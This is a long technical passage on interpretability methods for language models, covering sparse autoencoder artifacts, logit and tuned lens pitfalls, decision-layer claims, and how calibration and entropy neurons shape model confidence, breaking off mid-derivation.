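Weak activations seem to be less clear than strong ones, but they still carry meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested 56 features from TopK autoencoders. A person saw five text excerpts, four of which activated a feature at a similar strength, and had to find the one that didn't. People succeeded 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest activations, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features.

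In another version, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one at a different strength. A language model picked out a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. This is hard to explain if most features have one meaning and are either on or off. Some features may represent a degree of something, while others may mean different things at different strengths.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tried to eliminate weak activations by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1. This made the average feature in transcoders for a small language model easier to interpret. However, the transcoders reproduced the model less well, and some features fired extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. These very frequent features were hard to interpret, and when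 features were weighted by how often they fired, the ordinary version was slightly more interpretable. The researchers suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into the frequent features.

The unclear features also contributed to the model's performance. The researchers sorted features into groups by interpretability, with about the same number of activations in each, and ablated one group at a time. Nearly all groups had the same effect on the model's loss, and only two groups of very interpretable features differed noticeably.

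The information may not always have to move elsewhere. In a single run on a larger model, on-off features scored higher even when weighted by frequency. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on-off features add no significant reconstruction loss and that fewer features fire very often. Its training method differs in that it directly discourages features from being active across many inputs.

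A feature with a strength of zero isn't necessarily absent, either. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined features that had been active and then switched off. In autoencoders for Gemma models, the model's vector at the relevant noun often still pointed weakly in the feature's direction. In Mistral 7B, most of these features had clearly turned negative. The cutoff therefore hides weak traces in some models more than in others.

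### How the sparsity rule changes the picture

An L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are and can erase weak ones. If a feature's true contribution has length $c$, the autoencoder chooses the length $s$ that minimises the squared error plus the penalty:

$$(c - s)^2 + \lambda s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \max\!\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.8 and a contribution of 0.2 disappears. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured this shrinkage by adjusting the strengths after training, which raised them by 22.5% for an L1 autoencoder and hardly changed them for a TopK one.

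Shrinkage can make a shared feature seem to belong to only one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied dictionaries that cover both the original Gemma 2 2B and its chat-trained version. If a concept contributes 1 to the chat model and 0.2 to the original, the penalty in the example above leaves 0.8 and 0, so the concept looks new. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 features seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most were also present in the original. Keeping only the largest activations across a batch of texts largely removed this artifact.

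*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that TopK can instead make a feature look more important than it is. Massive activations, the extreme values that often accompany attention sinks, can put most of the variation in a model's activations along one direction. Suppose part of an activation vector is (10, 0), with the first coordinate along that direction. A dictionary can rebuild it with one feature along (1, 0) at a strength of 10, or with two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), at a strength of 8.33 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK allows both solutions. In the second, ablating the first feature leaves (5, −6.67), which has a large second coordinate that the model never produced. The feature then looks crucial because removing it breaks the cancellation.

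In such cases, the features that look most important depend largely on chance. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run. In the five most affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly picked features would have no match. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of top features with a match from 6% to 95% in GPT-2. The penalty discourages the two-feature solution because that solution needs a total strength of 16.7 instead of 10. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

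Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an autoencoder allowed too few active features per token mixes features that tend to occur together, and they conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have this problem. One active feature in such an autoencoder may therefore stand for several in the model.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Whatever a dictionary can't express with its few active features ends up in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. Researchers usually report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, and a high figure can hide a large error. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

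$$\text{total unexplained} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained outside that direction}$$

In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, $1 - w$ is about 0.0011. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Training them without that direction reduced the missed share by about a third.

The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activation. That half seems to contain features that a larger dictionary could still learn. The other half stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew in the middle layers they studied, so larger dictionaries may not capture it. Adding either half back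 to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

Explained variance is also a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a simple test on artificial data with 3,200 known features. One autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that, in real language models, some dictionaries explained less variance than standard ones but preserved the model's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced activations in several layers. A more direct test is to insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen.

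Even readable features can have many connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, rewrote a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. But a connection's size was a poor guide to its effect. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favoured the continuation "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data.

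In a random sample of connections, nearly half improved the model's predictions on average. An estimated 2.4% of all connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but reaching 99% takes an estimated 13.6%, or about 45 million connections.

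## When layer-by-layer predictions suggest a single moment of decision

A decision can also look concentrated in depth, as if one layer had made it. Researchers can read off a language model's provisional answer after each layer, usually with the logit lens, which dates from 2020. They often find almost no sign of an answer through most of the network, then a confident answer within a few layers. Such a jump is sometimes real, but the lens can also produce one when many layers contribute equally, or when a layer only converts existing information into a form that the output layer can read.

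### How the logit lens works

The lens uses the model's own output layer and needs no training:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, usually at the last token.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to $h_\ell$.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Apply softmax, and repeat for every layer.

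$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

At the last layer, this reproduces the model's actual output, so it's a quick way to check the code. Rana (2026) reports in *Semantic Gravity Wells* that the paper's first version applied the final normalization twice at that layer.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. If the right answer ranks first after layer 20, the first 20 layers are enough to produce it. If it ranks low, the answer may still be present in a form that later layers can use but the output layer can't.

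### Equal steps that look like a jump

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. All logits stay at zero except that of the right answer, which gains exactly 1 in every layer. Its probability after layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = \frac{e^{\ell}}{e^{\ell} + 49{,}999} = \sigma(\ell - 10.8)$$

| Layer | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 6% |
| 11 | 11 | 54% |
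| 14 | 14 | 96% |
| 17 | 17 | 99.8% |

A plot of these probabilities suggests that the model makes no progress toward the answer until about layer 8 and has reached its decision by layer 14, although every layer adds the same amount to the answer's logit. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% always takes an increase of 4.4 logits, but the layers where this happens depend on the competing tokens. With three competitors instead of 49,999, the answer would pass 50% at layer 2.

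Ranking the possible answers by logit would put the decision at yet another point, layer 1, because the right answer has the highest logit from there onwards. Its probability at that layer is still about 0.005%. Plotting the log-odds avoids the problem, because in this example they form a straight line, $\ell - 10.8$.

Some late jumps have causes other than the softmax curve. Rana asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers while forbidding the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. According to the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 and changed sharply in layers 22 to 27. The layers contributed very unequally. On prompts that strongly invited the forbidden word, the feed-forward block of layer 27 alone added 12.4 to that word's logit when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed. These figures are for a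 single logit, so some of the increase may have been common to all tokens.

Rana also copied the last position's residual stream from a run without the prohibition into the run with it. When the model had obeyed, copying after layer 25 or any earlier layer raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. Copying after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and copying after layer 27 raised it by 0.38, which is the full difference between the two runs because only the output layer comes after layer 27. The prohibition's effect therefore seems to reach the last position mostly in the final two layers, although these are again probabilities, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. Copying after layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect, but Rana notes that later layers could still read the prohibition from other positions.

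### Vectors that the output layer was not trained to read

The final normalization and the output matrix were trained on vectors from the last layer, but the lens applies them to vectors from earlier layers, which causes two further distortions.

The normalization's divisor can make a decision look sudden. Suppose the right answer's score is 14 before the division and all others are zero, but a large component unrelated to the answer makes the divisor 2. The lens then shows a logit of 7 and a probability of 2%. If the next layer cancels the unrelated component and the divisor falls to 1, the logit becomes 14 and the probability 96%, although this layer added nothing in favour of the answer. The divisor can also exaggerate what early layers contribute directly, because the residual stream usually grows with depth and the lens therefore divides early vectors by a smaller number than the complete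 model does.

Belrose and colleagues describe two related problems with the lens. A few entries of the residual stream often vary much more than the rest, but only in some layers. In Pythia 12B, for instance, two such entries first appear at layer 4. The later layers may also add roughly the same vector to every token, and the output layer may rely on this constant, which the lens leaves out.

The other distortion arises because intermediate layers can store information in different directions from the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that a layer can use any direction that suits later computations, and that only the last layers must match the output matrix. Suppose the output layer takes an answer's score from the first entry of a two-entry vector. If layer 10 stores the answer as (0, 5), the lens gives it a score of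 zero. If layer 11 turns this into (5, 0), the answer seems to appear first at layer 11, although layer 10 held the same amount of information.

The lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a small translator for each layer while leaving the model itself unchanged. The *tuned lens* multiplies the intermediate vector by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$ before applying the ordinary lens:

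$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

The matrix can rotate and rescale the information, and the constant can replace the average output of the missing layers. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution for the same text, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Belrose and colleagues chose this target instead of the correct next token so that training wouldn't reward the translators for learning facts that the model hadn't learned.

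The original paper also measured the logit lens's bias towards some tokens by averaging each token's probability over many texts and comparing the averages with those of the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias. A change in the logit lens's probabilities from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a decrease in this bias rather than new evidence for an answer, and intermediate probabilities aren't calibrated measures of confidence.

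The choice of lens can reverse a finding about when models decide. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. They expected examples that a model learns late in training to have greater prediction depth. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation between prediction depth and how late an example was learned was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation in eight of eleven tasks.

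Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, compared the lenses in every layer of GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. The table shows how often each lens ranked the correct next token first, for 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
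| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At layer 6, the model has reached 28% of its final accuracy when measured with the logit lens and 49% when measured with the tuned lens. The logit lens therefore makes the rise look later and steeper. The two lenses give the same result at the last layer, where the hidden state needs no translation.

Neither column suggests a single moment of decision, since no layer adds more than 6.8 points. But an average over many tokens could hide sudden decisions at different depths. In Balogh's examples, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from layer 0, while "second", as the unit for the speed of light, becomes the top prediction only at layer 11. Some correct predictions are also lost in later layers. With the tuned lens, 47% of correct tokens ranked first at some layer, but only 39% did at the last layer.

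### The Hard Decision Layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) argues that models answering multiple-choice questions do commit to an answer at one layer. The researchers tested four models on 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. After each layer, they used the logit lens at the last position to rank the letters A to D. They defined the *Hard Decision Layer* as the one where the letter the model finally chooses improves most in average rank.

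These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions:

| Model | Hard Decision Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 → 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 → 1.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 → 1.36 |

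The paper describes the accuracies before and after the jump inconsistently, in one place as averages over many layers and in another as values for two neighbouring layers. Averages would show a gap even if accuracy rose gradually. But the ranks come from neighbouring layers, and in Qwen they change from near chance (2.5) to almost always first. The jump also occurs at the same layer for all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, and for three of the four in Llama and Granite.

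The definition guarantees that every model has a Hard Decision Layer, because every curve has a steepest step. The size of that step is the evidence for a commitment, and it varies a lot. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, almost nothing changes after that layer. Llama gains another 17 points of accuracy in later layers, which means that much of its decision is still unsettled at that point.

Softmax can't explain these jumps, because it never changes the order of the logits. Neither can the normalization's divisor, because all four models use RMSNorm, which divides every logit by the same number. The learned gain can affect the order, but the lens applies the same gain at every layer, so it acts as part of the output matrix. The remaining possible artifact is a mismatch of directions. Before layer 25, Qwen may represent its chosen letter in a direction that the output layer doesn't use.

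Ranking alone can also exaggerate a jump. Suppose the four letters' logits differ by at most 0.2 after layer 24, for reasons unrelated to the question. If layers 25 to 36 each add 0.5 to the right letter's logit, that letter ranks first from layer 25 onwards, although layer 25 contributes only a twelfth of the total gain of 6. A plot of the logit gap between the top two letters would show whether this happens in Qwen.

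A third possibility is that the model chooses an *option* earlier and only converts it to a letter at the Hard Decision Layer. The type of label affects the results. On the science dataset QASC, Qwen's accuracy with letters rises from 0.31 to 0.70 at layer 25 and ends at 0.72. With roman numerals, it rises from 0.27 to 0.57 and ends at 0.77, so a fifth of all answers become correct only after the supposed commitment. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that roman numerals may be rarer in the multiple-choice questions in training data. They also acknowledge that intermediate layers may give higher scores to other forms of the same answer, such as "b" or "second", which their ranking leaves out.

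### What patching would show

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal varied the labels and the number of options and fine-tuned two of the models, but they did not intervene on activations. They propose removing the layers after the Hard Decision Layer to save computation. The lens amounts to a model without its later layers, so their accuracy figures already indicate the loss, which would be close to zero for Qwen on CommonsenseQA and about 17 points for Llama. The results therefore support the claim that Qwen's later layers aren't needed to rank the letters, but not that its earlier layers hadn't yet chosen.

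Patching could test the second claim. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses pairs of questions that a model answers correctly with different letters. An experimenter could copy the last position's residual stream from one run into the other after each layer in turn. If the answer switches only from layer 25 onwards, the information about the letter reaches the last position at that layer. The experimenter would then have to patch the positions of the options in earlier layers. If that also switches the answer, layer 25 may only be transferring a choice that the model had already made at other positions.

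Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, ran experiments of this kind on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from an activation vector. The probes could identify the winning option in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in late layers at the tokens just before the answer letter. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, the early signal followed the winning option's place in the list and the late signal followed its letter. A letter that appears suddenly at the last position may therefore come from the second stage of a two-stage process.

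When Wong and colleagues replaced only the part of the vector that the winner probes used, the effect was negligible at the line break after the last option and large just before the answer. But copying *whole* vectors at the line breaks after the two options involved, with the options matched by content, restored 70% to 102% of the lost logit for the right letter. The earlier positions therefore influence the answer, but apparently not through the directions that the winner probes used.

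### A jet classifier that seemed to decide in one block

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) checked a similar jump in a particle physics model. They trained a transformer with 1.3 million parameters to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from ordinary jets. A jet is a spray of particles from a high-energy collision. Four attention layers process the particles, and two "class attention" blocks then gather the results for the final classification.

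The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary jet. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They applied the logit lens after each stage and also trained a new linear probe there:

| Stage | Logit lens | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| Attention layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
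| Attention layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Attention layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Attention layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| Class block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Class block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The logit lens suggests that the first class block made the whole decision. Rai and Ganguly call this conclusion "premature", because the probe did almost as well after the first attention layer as at the end. In their view, the class block mostly rotates existing information into the directions that the output layer uses. The lens's AUC of 0.111 after layer 4 also hints at this. It is far worse than chance, and reversing every prediction would raise it to 0.889, so the vectors at that point clearly contained information about the answer.

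Ablations confirmed that the earlier layers matter. In five separately trained copies of the network, disabling one head in the first attention layer lowered the average margin for top-quark jets by 1.49 logits, and disabling one in the second layer lowered it by 1.47. With only six of the sixteen heads in the attention layers active, the AUC was still 0.953. Those six heads aren't uniquely responsible, since 8 of 200 random sets of six did at least as well.

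Other results are harder to interpret. Disabling two similar first-layer heads together lowered the margin by 0.73, less than disabling the stronger one alone. Rai and Ganguly take this as a sign of redundancy, but if the heads could replace each other, we would expect disabling both to lower the margin by more than the sum of the separate drops. Rai and Ganguly also divide by a very small number to compute their patching scores, because corrupting the input moved the average margin only from 0.02 to 0.09. The largest score, 4.25, corresponds to a shift of only 0.29 logits.

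The researchers did not ablate the class blocks. Their tests show that the attention layers contribute to the decision, but they do not show that the first class block adds only a rotation.

### Information that the model may not use

A high probe score at layer 1 shows that the answer is easy to compute from that layer's activations, but not that the network has computed it. The probe reached an AUC of 0.918 even on the input vectors, before the network had applied any attention. It learned from the true labels, so it could combine the particles' properties into its own classifier, whether or not the network uses the same combination.

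The same objection applies to lenses in general. Barez and colleagues describe a decoded token as at most information someone could recover from the activation. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top ranks.

The tuned lens is less exposed to this objection than the jet probe, because it learns from the model's output instead of the true answers. But Petrowitsch and colleagues cite the criticism that it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer too early. Suppose the prompt is "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" and a middle layer represents only "heart" so far. If "heart" is a good predictor of "four" in similar texts, training the lens to match the model's output will reward a translator that turns "heart" into "four". The lens would then display the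 answer several layers before the model computes it. Such shortcuts could account for part of the tuned lens's 8-point lead at layer 6 of GPT-2, and we can't distinguish them from better translation by accuracy alone.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens and the model depend on the same information. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they found the directions in layer 18 whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely mainly on irrelevant features. But the effects are averages over many texts, so they can't show that the model uses a particular early prediction on a particular prompt.

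A newer variant, the *Jacobian lens*, replaces the trained translator with a matrix of derivatives for each layer. The matrix describes how a small change in the residual stream at that layer would change the final residual stream at the same and later positions, averaged over many ordinary texts. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, this ties the reading to causal effects instead of correlations. But the matrix describes only the effects of very small changes, so saturation can hide contributions, as it does with other gradients. The average over texts also may not fit the prompt being studied.

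A model can use the right answer internally and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that picks moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network normalizes the residual stream itself after every addition, so the researchers adapted the lens by setting the later layers' outputs to zero but keeping their normalizations. They collected 8,648 puzzles that some intermediate layer solved but the final output did not.

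The network was apparently looking ahead in its usual way, although with fifteen layers, some of these solutions could be lucky guesses. Patching showed that the squares of later moves in the winning line had unusually large effects on the right move's log-odds, as they do in puzzles the network solves. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention module, so the final feed-forward block must have displaced it. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously lost.

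## What a very confident output does and does not show

The top probability that users see in the final output depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose four components add 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the right answer's logit lead over the only other answer. The margin is 2 and the probability is σ(2) = 88%. If all logits double, the margin is 4 and the probability is 98%. The ranking is unchanged, the largest component still supplies half the margin, and the effective number of components is 2.9 in both cases. The rise from 88% to 98% is therefore not evidence of how the margin is divided among the components. Which probability is better calibrated depends on how often such answers are right.

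### Calibration and its error measure

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) defines this for a model that chooses among $k$ options:

$$P(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 1/k \text{ to } 1$$

Of all the answers that the model gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. The most common measure of failure, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

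$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The calibration error is 0.10, and three quarters of it comes from the most confident answers. A model with the same 73% accuracy that gave every answer 73% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

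### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for an overconfident model is *temperature scaling*, which uses the temperature $\tau$ in the softmax formula:

1. Collect the model's logits for a set of questions with known answers.
2. Find the value of $\tau$ that gives the right answers the lowest average negative log-probability.
3. Divide the logits by this value for all later questions, and apply softmax as usual.

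Suppose a model always answers two-option questions with a margin of 4, so it is 98% confident each time, but only 88% of its answers are right. Dividing its scores by the best temperature, about 2, lowers the margin to 2, the confidence to 88%, and the average negative log-probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.37. The model still gives the same answers, because temperature doesn't change which option scores higher.

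Temperature scaling also happens after the network has finished its work. As *UAT-LITE* (2026) notes, it adjusts confidence without altering internal representations. Every margin in the formula for causal concentration is divided by the same $\tau$, which cancels:

$$\frac{M/\tau - M_{-S}/\tau}{M/\tau - M_{-\text{all}}/\tau} = \frac{M - M_{-S}}{M - M_{-\text{all}}} = C(S)$$

An engineer can set the confidence anywhere between chance and near-certainty without changing the fraction of the margin that any set of components accounts for.

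A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between kinds of question. Suppose half the questions in the example are about history, where 98% of the answers are right, and half are about chemistry, where 78% are right. At a temperature of 2, the model is 88% confident in both. The overall calibration error falls from 0.10 to zero, but the history answers, which were well calibrated, are now underconfident by 10 points. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) tested twelve language models and found that temperature scaling and another correction based only on confidence improved calibration overall, but often made it worse for groups of inputs that had been well calibrated.

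*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports that intervening on attention heads during inference consistently improved calibration on a set of science questions, whereas temperature scaling gave moderate or inconsistent gains. Some heads evidently affect how confident the output is, but this doesn't mean that they supplied the answer.

### Neurons that change confidence but hardly the answer

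Some neurons affect almost nothing except the model's confidence. Researchers call them *confidence neurons* or *entropy neurons*. They act through the final normalization and mainly change the entropy of the output distribution, which is low when the model is confident.

Suppose the right answer's lead is 20 before the final normalization, and the residual stream has length 5. The model divides by this length, which gives a lead of 4 and a probability of 98%. Now a neuron adds a vector of length 8.66 that is at right angles to the stream and has no direct effect on any token's score. The stream's length becomes $\sqrt{25 + 75} = 10$, so the lead falls to 2 and the probability to 88%, the same result as raising the temperature from 1 to 2.

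Direct logit attribution with a frozen divisor gives this neuron a value of zero. The neuron favours neither answer and halves the lead of whichever one is ahead. Ablating it and recomputing the divisor raises the right answer's margin from 2 to 4, so an experimenter who measures the logit difference would wrongly conclude that the neuron strongly opposes the right answer.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out this mechanism. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output weights that barely affected the logits. Training normally includes a penalty on large weights, so these neurons probably did something useful. To find them, Stolfo and colleagues looked for a large output vector $w$ with a low value of

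$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\big[\cos(u_t, w)\big]$$

where $u_t$ is the output matrix's vector for token $t$. A low variance means that the neuron pushes all tokens' logits by similar amounts, and softmax cancels a push that all logits share.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with the final divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. It made a large difference for six entropy neurons, and for some of them only a small fraction of the effect on the loss remained. These neurons therefore act mostly through the divisor.

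GPT-2 Small's output matrix converts a vector of 768 entries into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost only in these directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repetition, the model could copy each next token from the first occurrence, so it became very confident. One entropy neuron also became more active and reduced this confidence. When the researchers limited the neuron to its average activation from the first occurrence, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%.

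Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made this neuron less active, so the heads that help the model copy the next token also activate a neuron that lowers the model's confidence in that token. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented a much larger loss when the model was confidently wrong.

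Whether a decision is causally concentrated can therefore depend on which output the experimenter measures. In the repeated text, a single neuron has a large effect on the entropy, while the choice of token comes mostly from other components.

### Confidence after LayerNorm removal

If entropy neurons act through the final normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 Medium. The same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons in the original model, a version fine-tuned with LayerNorm, and the LayerNorm-free version, and they had large output weights in all three.

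Replacing any one of the three neurons' activations with its average increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Replacing all three lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%, while neither changed in the model without LayerNorm. This confirms that the neurons depend on the normalization and shows that a neuron can have no effect even when its weights make it look important.

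The LayerNorm-free model was more confident than the original. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86, and its calibration error was 0.034. The paper gives the original's calibration error as 0.0019, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Since 0.0019 is far outside that interval, the intended figure is probably 0.019, which would mean the error rose by a factor of 1.8 rather than 18.

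Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this overconfidence. Removing LayerNorm lowered entropy by 12% in GPT-2 Medium, but removing the three neurons from the original model lowered it by only a little over 3%. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the version fine-tuned with LayerNorm. Its entropy then matched that of the LayerNorm-free model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a 2026 conference presentation of the same work by Baroni, Khara and colleagues, still lists the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

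Fine-tuning may also have contributed. The entropy figures for GPT-2 Medium compare the LayerNorm-free model with the original, which had no extra training. For GPT-2 XL, figures for all three versions are available:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

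In GPT-2 Medium, ordinary fine-tuning raised confidence more than removing LayerNorm did, but only the model without LayerNorm was worse calibrated. Baroni and colleagues say in a summary of the work that entropy neurons have much less influence in the largest GPT-2 models, so these results may not carry over to larger models.

Normalization also limits confidence by limiting the size of the logits. LayerNorm gives the vector a length of at most $\sqrt{H}$ before the gain, or 40 in GPT-2 XL. Without LayerNorm, the logits can grow without bound. A few unusual text samples drove up the average loss of the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL, and its loss on single tokens reached about 5 million. The right token's logit must have been about 5 million below the highest one, so the unbounded scale made the model extremely confident in a wrong token.

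### How later training changes calibration

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. They then use *post-training*, often with reinforcement learning, to make it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Several recent studies find that post-training makes models overconfident.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. Each base model gave high-confidence wrong answers to between 38 and 104 questions, at most 0.5% of the total. After post-training, models often gave invented answers a probability of 95% or more. The calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. Both are fairly small models from 2024, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report of the same kind of effect in the much larger GPT-4.

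A two-answer question shows how the training goal alone can raise confidence. Suppose the available evidence makes answer A right 70% of the time. A base model learns by minimising the negative log-probability of the right answer. If it gives A a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

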